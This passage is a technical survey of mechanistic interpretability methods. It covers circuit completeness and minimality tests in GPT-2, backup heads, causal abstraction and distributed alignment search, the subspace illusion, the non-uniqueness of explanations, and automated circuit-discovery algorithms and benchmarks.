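As the max network showed, a faithful circuit can still leave out a redundant path. Removing the path it does contain from both the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the model still works and the circuit doesn't. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when they lose the same parts. For every set K of components in the circuit,

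|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are too many sets to test, so the team tried ten random sets, each whole class of heads, and sets that a search procedure assembled to make the difference as large as possible. The random sets and the classes gave small differences. The search found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team couldn't explain what the circuit was missing.

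Minimality checks for unnecessary parts. For every component v there should be a set K of other components such that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. K is there to take away the substitutes that could hide v's contribution. For example, once the team had removed the other two duplicate token heads, removing head 0.1 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Every head changed the result by at least 1 percent of F(M), but some barely passed. Removing head 9.0 moved it only from 0.45 to 0.41, after the team had removed most of the other name-moving heads.

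A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three less tidy heads, shows why the team wanted more than faithfulness. It differed from the model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. Leaving out harmful heads can compensate for leaving out helpful ones, a problem that *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes as unsolved. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the small circuit was incomplete, but the search procedure found equally serious gaps in both circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, later found that faithfulness scores can favour the worse of two circuits of the same size.

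### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers to check whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects on the answer. Other heads had begun to contribute more, and the negative name movers had become less harmful, with one of them, head 10.7, now even helping.

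Among the heads not already in another class, the team chose the eight with the strongest direct effects after the ablation. Four of them behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two mainly attended to "John". The label "backup" therefore reflects when these heads become important more than it reflects a shared algorithm. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random, but they didn't test this.

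In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind described similar compensation and called it self-repair. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, they found that it made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference, removing it would lower the difference by only 0.6. The head's effect is usually still detectable, but the head looks much less important than it was in the unedited model.

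Backup heads can compensate when another head is removed, so ranking heads by the drop in performance after each removal may put a well-backed-up head below one that normally does less. Path patching avoids some of this problem by freezing the other heads while it measures a head's direct effect. Removing whole groups of heads can expose the backups, but the remaining heads may play different roles in the damaged model. It is also unclear whether a head that contributes little until another fails belongs in the circuit. Wang and colleagues included the backups, which helped the circuit match the model's response to ablation, though an explanation of the intact model might give the backups only a minor role.

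### A model for later circuit claims

When the study appeared, few researchers had tried anything similar in a language model that people used. Bau Lab's course page *Circuit Discovery* notes that earlier work had mostly examined individual components and that researchers began to explore whole circuits in 2022. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the study "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. It combined a clear task, a stated algorithm, named components and numerical tests that the proposed explanation could fail, all of which later researchers could reuse.

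The task was also convenient because the answer is a single token and researchers can vary the names, places and wording separately. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists both features among its reasons for still using the task, along with the existing research for comparison. Geng and colleagues also used the published circuit as one of their reference circuits in 2026.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and that they had left the rescaling steps and the MLPs out of the circuit. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them lowered the average logit difference to −1.1, so on average the model scored the wrong name higher. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLPs whose contribution nobody had explained. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version,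 only a few heads affected the answer directly, but some of them did not attend to either name.

The sentences also covered a narrow range, since all of them came from 15 templates filled with 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. In most, two people are somewhere together and one gives something to the other. Patching supports conclusions only about the kinds of prompt that researchers tested, so the scores don't show whether GPT-2 uses the same circuit when a sentence is longer, has three people in it or identifies people by something other than a name.

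The team also tested the model on text that did not follow the templates. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the indirect object should cause errors. They tried passages in which John and Mary go to a store, a second sentence mentions Mary again ("Mary had a good day"), and the last one begins "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added text alone did not cause the errors.

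The result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, though Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their account didn't cover.

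## Causal abstraction and whether explanations are unique, 2021 to 2025

The faithfulness, completeness and minimality tests all compare a circuit's score with the full model's. None of them involves the algorithm the circuit supposedly carries out, so two researchers could accept the same 26 heads in GPT-2 and still disagree about what the heads compute. From 2021, a group based mainly at Stanford University developed a definition of when a network carries out an algorithm. Other researchers then looked for algorithms that meet such a standard, and often found a great many in the same network.

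### Testing a network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explained its method with an imaginary network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result, S, in some group of neurons, L, and then adds z.

They test this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that checks the network's output against the algorithm's prediction. They patch L from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base, then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the unedited network outputs 6. If the source is (4, 5, 6), the swap changes S from 3 to 9 and the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should output 12 too.

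A single match proves little. The table shows what the network would output if L held something else, for this source and for another one:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

A network that adds y and z first would also pass with the first source, but not with the second. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs, which for three digits means a million ordered pairs.

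Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition. The researcher sorts the neurons into groups, one for each variable in the algorithm, with a leftover group for neurons that the algorithm ignores. A translation rule turns each group's activations into a value of its variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every edit to the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

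translation of the network's state after the edit = algorithm's state after the matching edit

Trained networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The score depends on which swaps researchers try. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, an evaluation that swaps each variable with a probability of 0.1 supports a different claim from one that uses 0.5, because the second disturbs the network much more.

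The 2021 study also tested networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A version of BERT reached 88.5 percent accuracy, compared with 46.3 percent for a recurrent network. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, and combines the results step by step.

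Geiger and colleagues tried swaps between all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, for each variable and each candidate location. They looked for the largest subset of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer in both directions. For almost every variable, they found substantial subsets in BERT and much smaller ones in the recurrent network. This supports the algorithm only for part of the data, and they chose that part by looking for agreement. Someone would still have to show that those examples can be recognised in advance.

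Probes could detect the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location tested, even after the team used a control task to correct for memorisation. But the swaps changed the answer as predicted at only a few locations, and worked best in BERT's fourth layer.

### Replacing what should not matter

In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing. It checks that swaps preserve the model's performance when the hypothesis implies they should, whereas an interchange intervention usually checks that a swap changes the output as predicted.

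To test whether L holds only x + y in the adding network, a researcher can run the input (1, 2, 3) and replace L's activation with one from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8). If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay at 6. If L actually held y + z, the output would change to 1 + 8 = 9. Components that play no part in the hypothesis get activations from random inputs. The researcher makes all the permitted replacements together, drawing new inputs for different parts of the calculation, and measures how much worse the model performs across a dataset.

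This test is good at detecting when a hypothesis leaves something out, but poor at detecting when it includes too much. Suppose someone proposes that L holds x and y separately. The permitted replacements must then keep both numbers the same, so the proposal passes even if L holds only their sum. Under a hypothesis that every detail matters, nothing can be replaced, so the hypothesis cannot fail. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows more to be replaced.

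### Learning where a variable is stored

The first interchange interventions swapped whole groups of neurons. This fails if two variables share the same neurons, as in an example that Geiger and colleagues give in the 2023 paper. Two neurons hold two variables, a and b, on axes tilted by 20 degrees:

neuron 1 = 0.94·a + 0.34·b

neuron 2 = −0.34·a + 0.94·b

Swapping either neuron changes a mixture of a and b. Rotating the pair of activations back by 20 degrees gives each variable its own axis, so the researcher can swap each one separately.

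In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns it:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record one layer's activations for both.
2. Rotate both sets of activations to new axes.
3. Copy the coordinates reserved for the variable from the source to the base.
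4. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to bring them closer.

The network's weights stay fixed, and the researcher decides beforehand how many coordinates to reserve. After training, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on new swaps.

One test case is the hierarchical equality task. The network receives two pairs of shapes and should output "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. On the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". If we replace the first pair's result with the one from a source input that starts with square, triangle, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer should change to "true".

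Geiger and colleagues built one network by hand to follow this algorithm and confirmed that it passed every interchange intervention. They also trained a network on the task. Its weights did not show whether it used the algorithm, but distributed alignment search found a rotation under which the algorithm fitted the network.

### The subspace illusion

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that produces the predicted answers when patched. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that it can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use to carry the variable. A small linear network illustrates the problem. It should output its input, and it has three hidden units. On any input x, the first is x, the second is always 0 and the third is x. The output is

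2·h2 + h3

The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant because its value is 0 on every input. Only the third carries the number to the output.

Now take the direction that runs equally through the first two units, and measure a run's position along it by h1 + h2. That sum is 1 when the input is 1 and 5 when the input is 5. To patch the direction from the second run into the first, the researcher must raise the sum by 4, which adds 2 to each unit:

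| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the direction patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patched network gives the same output as it would for an input of 5, although h3 still holds 1. The disconnected unit, h1, determined the number to insert, and the dormant unit, h2, carried it to the output. Patching either unit alone would have had no effect, since the output does not depend on h1, and h2 is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues also reported such cases in language models, on the indirect-object task and in factual recall.

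Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, and Geiger was an author of both papers. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a patch, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) highlight another point from the reply, that the directions found by distributed alignment search still let researchers predict and control what a model does.

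Each side is right about part of what happens in the small network. The patched direction controls the output exactly as predicted for every pair of inputs. But a researcher who concluded that the network normally passes the number through h2 would be wrong. They could discover the mistake by noticing that h2 never equals 2 on an ordinary input, or by patching the two units separately. In a large model, it is much harder to tell which activations are ordinary and which parts of a direction to separate.

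### Counting explanations of XOR

In the illusion, an explanation passes the test but is wrong about normal operation. Méloux and colleagues asked more broadly whether the standard tests single out one explanation. They borrowed the question from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can single out one set of parameters. They chose networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation.

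Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Many sequences of logic gates produce this result, including

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

In the first of two strategies, Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible subgraph on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations in each circuit. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

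One set of activations can fit several logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if the researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and "A and B" if the cut-off is 1.5. The activations don't determine which cut-off is right, and the choice affects which gates can come after this one.

In the second strategy, they started with an algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that matched its variables. They tested only two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed, but found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each of the two. This result is more troubling than the first because these mappings also correctly predicted the effects of editing the network, whereas the interpretations of circuits only had to be consistent with the activations.

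The team then repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because the team skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

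These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so many different explanations can fit all of them. When the team trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, then changed little. Language models perform a huge number of tasks with the same neurons, so they may allow fewer explanations per task than the smallest networks did.

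A larger network still had many circuits. The team trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which were small enough to search. They couldn't search the earlier layers, but if those contain even one valid circuit, it can be combined with any of the 3,209. Nobody has done a comparable count for a full language model because it has too many subgraphs to list.

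### When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of individual neurons, and distributed alignment search allows a layer's activations to be rotated first. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function of the activations, even a highly non-linear one, which the definition of causal abstraction permits.

They proved that under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it:

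- There are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of texts and digital images.
- Every layer's activations still identify the input.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

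The adding network shows why the theorem is true. Suppose the network adds x and y first, but a researcher claims that it adds y and z first. As long as a layer's activations identify all three numbers, an unrestricted mapping can calculate y + z from them and present the result as one of its coordinates. When the researcher swaps that coordinate, the reverse mapping can produce an activation that leads the network to the predicted answer. The network then seems to contain the variable y + z, even though the mapping calculated it.

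To test whether this happens in practice, the team trained mappings of increasing complexity on a small network that performed the hierarchical equality task with more than 99 percent accuracy. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy for the obvious algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence about where the network stores the variables. With a non-linear mapping, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, which removed that evidence. The most complex mapping scored over 80 percent even on an untrained network with random weights.

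The team also used the indirect-object task with Pythia language models ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver's name was the first or second of the two names in the sentence. With non-linear mappings, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly before any training. It could also be aligned with the two smallest models even though they never learned the task. Because the method finds the same algorithm in a trained model, in one that fails at the task and in one with random weights, we cannot use it to learn what training produced.

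Sutter and colleagues also tested another algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first input and works out the rest in one step. Every mapping they tried, including the non-linear ones, scored around 50 percent. They suspect that their mapping was too small, since the first input does seem to be recoverable from the activations. So a proof that a mapping exists doesn't mean it is easy to learn, and failing to find one doesn't show that the network lacks the algorithm.

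### Restricting the mapping

The most direct remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. This assumes that networks represent variables linearly, with each variable occupying its own direction or flat subspace. Some of the results favour this choice, because rotations seemed to detect something the model had learned. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. The largest non-linear mapping scored almost perfectly before, during and after that point, while the score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

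Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task. Geiger and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, object to building linearity into the theory because it could rule out real structure in advance. They prefer to treat each choice of mapping as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. But a more flexible mapping will usually fit better, whether or not it describes the network better.

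Researchers had the same argument about large probes. Sutter and colleagues note that others have since adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction. Running the same search on a network with random weights is another useful control, as the Pythia results show.

Allowing only linear mappings also leaves two of the earlier problems unsolved. The subspace illusion involves a single direction, so it can still occur. The 159 mappings for XOR used groups of whole neurons, which is a stricter limit than linearity, so they would still be allowed.

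### Testing on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a mapping would work on sentences with names it had not seen in training. Interchange intervention accuracy was low, so the perfect scores had depended on the names used in training. They conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part in this kind of analysis, because the theorem guarantees that a mapping exists but not that it can be learned from limited data or applied to new inputs.

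This check is easy to run and informative, and it would expose many mappings that perform the computation they attribute to the network. It is less useful when several explanations make the same predictions everywhere. The XOR networks had only four input combinations, apart from small amounts of added noise, so researchers had no new cases on which to test the rival formulas. They would need a different kind of edit, such as changing two variables at once or using a value that no input produces. But values outside the normal range raise the problem of dormant pathways again, because the edit may reveal what the network can do rather than what it normally does.

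### Accepting several descriptions

Méloux and colleagues ask whether researchers need a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different entities but give the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that does so reliably may be good enough. They also considered choosing the simplest explanation, but simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it has one more node than a completely different one.

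Some of the variety may be superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All the circuits were for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, but some were extracted using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits contained different connections, partly because the search algorithm gives unstable results. Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare tokens also worked, which suggests that the models handled both in the same way.

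To check that their test could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorised answer. Ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the test detected this difference. It could still have missed very small effects or differences at the level of single features.

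Researchers can therefore accept that the copying task has many circuits without accepting that it has many mechanisms. That defence doesn't extend to the XOR network, where two different formulas each passed every swap. Either formula is enough for someone who only wants to control the network's output, but these tests can't show which one the network follows. Méloux and colleagues think such questions may have no unique answer.

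## Automated search for circuits, 2023 to 2026

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit through a long series of patching experiments, deciding after each one what to test next. From 2023, researchers began to automate this search. The first algorithm tested connections one at a time, which was slow. Later algorithms estimated the effects of all connections at once or learned which connections to keep.

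### Testing one edge at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided the manual work of finding a circuit into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. They then decide what counts as a component, such as an attention head or a single neuron. Finally, they patch activations repeatedly until only the connections that matter for the behaviour remain. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step.

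ACDC represents the model as a graph of attention heads and MLPs. Since they all share the residual stream, there is an edge from every component to every component in a later layer. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. To remove an edge, the algorithm replaces what one component contributes to another with the value from a corrupted prompt, while other components still receive the original. The search works as follows:

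1. Start with the whole graph and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. Remove one edge leading into the current component.
3. Run the model and compare its predictions with those of the unedited model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
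5. Test the component's other incoming edges in the same way, then move on to the next component.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. ACDC tests each edge in a graph it has already pruned, so the order of the tests can affect the result. In the earlier network that outputs the larger of two equal units, ACDC would remove whichever edge it tested first and keep the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a toy transformer where either of two heads could produce the output alone.

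They also tested ACDC on behaviours that other researchers had already explained by hand. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small should complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a higher number. The corrupted prompts use a start year ending in 01, so low numbers can also be correct. ACDC kept 68 edges, which were all in the manual circuit and covered all five of its component types. The team's version of the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them.

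On the indirect-object task, ACDC returned nine heads, all from the list of 26 that Wang and colleagues had published. It missed the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer. With a much lower threshold, it kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, along with many heads not on the list. These extra heads could be mistakes by the algorithm or heads missing from the manual circuit. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that circuits found by people are not a fully reliable standard.

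The run that found the nine heads took eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It used 50 prompts from a single template and did not separate a head's queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### Estimating the effect with a gradient

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided running the model once for every edge. They used attribution patching, a shortcut that Nanda had proposed. Let e be the activation an edge carries and L(e) the measure of the model's behaviour. If L is close to a straight line between the clean and corrupted values of e, then

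L(corrupted e) ≈ L(clean e) + (corrupted e − clean e) · ∂L/∂e

where the gradient, ∂L/∂e, is the slope of L at the clean value. Moving L(clean e) to the other side gives the estimated effect of patching:

estimated effect = (corrupted e − clean e) · ∂L/∂e

Edge attribution patching (EAP) gets the activations from one run on each prompt and the gradients for every edge from one backward pass through the model. It ranks the edges by the absolute value of this estimate and keeps as many of the top ones as the researcher wants.

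The estimate fails when the slope at the clean value is misleading. Suppose the measure is min(e, 1), the smaller of e and 1, and that e is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Patching changes the measure from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the measure is flat at e = 3, because a small change in e leaves it at 1. The gradient is therefore 0, and so is the estimate:

(0 − 3) · 0 = 0

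EAP would rank this edge last. It also can't use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero before any edit, which makes every gradient zero.

The estimates can be poor even where the gradient isn't zero. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching effects in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation and tended to be about twice as large as the real effects. Yet EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, which suggests that a rough estimate is often enough to separate important edges from the rest. On the Python task, running EAP first and then pruning the result with ACDC worked better than EAP alone.

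### Averaging the gradient along the way

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed the problem of flat gradients with integrated gradients, the method that researchers had earlier used to make saliency maps. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over points between the corrupted and clean values instead of taking it only at the clean one:

estimated effect = (corrupted e − clean e) · average gradient along the path

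In the example, the gradient of min(e, 1) is 1 while e is between 0 and 1, and 0 while e is between 1 and 3. The average over the whole path is 1/3, so the estimate is now right:

(0 − 3) · 1/3 = −1

A computer can only sample the path. Hanna and colleagues used five points, which here would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first lies on the slope, so the average would be 1/5 and the estimate −0.6. This is still much better than 0. In a real model, EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions and runs the whole model on each blend, so the same five runs serve every edge and none has to be moved separately. Since the activations on a blended input usually differ from those on the clean prompt, the method can also use KL divergence.

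Hanna and colleagues also argued that a circuit can share most of its components with a published one and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour, so they instead measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovered. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which most of the circuit depends on, whereas EAP-IG included it.

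EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on the six tasks. EAP-IG matched real patching better on which few dozen edges mattered most, although its total error in estimating patching effects was not consistently lower. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

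### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all judge edges individually, although ACDC does so in a graph that shrinks as it goes. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead searched for a good set of edges. They gave every edge a mask z between 0 and 1, which sets what the receiving component gets:

z · clean activation + (1 − z) · corrupted activation

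Each edge has a mask between 0, which leaves it out of the circuit, and 1, which includes it fully. Training adjusts all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed, with a loss that penalises both divergence from the model's predictions and too many edges. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Very small circuits were hard to produce with edge masks alone, so the team also gave each component a mask that can remove all its outgoing edges at once.

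Earlier studies had often scored circuits on the same prompts they used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate test prompts. These are their results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with each method removing about 96.6 percent of the edges:

| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
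| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

A circuit that gave each of the two names a probability of one half would have a divergence of 0.69 from a model that was certain of the right name. ACDC and EAP both did worse than that on these prompts, which came from 30 templates. Edge pruning's advantage was much smaller with a single template, so it depends partly on the choice of prompts.

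Edge pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges, though it needed 32 H100 graphics processors. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". With only instructions in the prompt, the full model was right 82 percent of the time, and a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79.25 percent. With three worked examples in the prompt, the full model scored 89.25 percent and a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25 percent. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests the model handles the two kinds of prompt in partly the same way.

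### Models with planted circuits

Researchers need to know the right answer beforehand to check a search properly. Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known exactly. One test program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x, and another reverses a list.

ACDC recovered the circuits of both compiled programs perfectly, but only when it replaced activations with zero. When it used activations from other inputs instead, its scores fell to 0.68 and 0.20. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Edge pruning also recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zero. Zero is a poor replacement in many language models, so these results don't show that the same settings will work elsewhere. The programs are also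 tiny, with circuits of 10 and 15 edges, and training might never produce weights like theirs.

The models in InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, are closer to ordinary networks because researchers train them to carry out a known computation instead of writing the weights directly. Geng and colleagues describe these models as semi-synthetic. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind on the indirect-object task for their own benchmark, *MIB*.

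### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also compares methods on models whose circuits nobody knows. Its tasks are indirect-object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model can do every task.

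Mueller and colleagues objected that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, and others wanted everything that affects the answer, including components that do harm. MIB therefore has two scores. Both start from

f = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

where the score is a logit difference and the empty circuit has every component ablated. The benchmark measures f for circuits that range from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If f were 1.5 at every size, the ratio would be 1.5 and the distance 0.5. Leaving out harmful heads can therefore improve the first score while making the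 second worse.

The table gives the distance for three combinations of model and task. The last column is the ranking score for the planted circuit, where higher is better:

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
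| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Attribution to whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Real patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, given that the other methods were designed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the result. The effects of removing edges one at a time may also be poor predictors of what happens when thousands are missing. But the learned masks, which consider edges together, did not come first either. Methods that select whole components are at a disadvantage because MIB counts all of a component's outgoing edges towards the size of the circuit.

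Three teams entered new methods for finding circuits in a public contest based on MIB, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG and edge pruning. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, this raised the performance ratio to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. A ratio that high means the circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the model does, so they are poor copies of the model even though they do the task well.

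Another team re-estimated each edge's effect on different samples of the training prompts and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. This method matched or beat the best earlier distances on several tasks, but did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a distance of 0.45 compared with about 0.14 for EAP-IG. The third team scored whole paths instead of edges. Its method had a distance of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen, so a method that works well on the most studied model can evidently fail on another. The rankings also depend on faithfulness scores, which can favour the worse of two circuits.

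### Reusing a search

All of these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune GPT-2 small for many behaviours. At each step the program can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all of one component's outgoing edges, or stop. It earns reward for making the circuit smaller and loses reward if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka trained it on twelve behaviours (four variants each of the indirect-object, Greater-Than and Python tasks) and tested it on seven new ones.

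The trained program found circuits for the new behaviours without further training, with faithfulness between about 0.83 and 1. A short extra round of training on each behaviour improved most of them. The table compares the smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.9, with the number of model runs in brackets. The last two behaviours were new to the program and include the extra training, whose cost the brackets leave out:

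| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 edges (4,383) | 100 edges | 464 edges (2,529) |
| Indirect object | 211 edges (11,918) | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges (2,528) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 edges (4,155) | 100 edges | 390 edges (2,422) |
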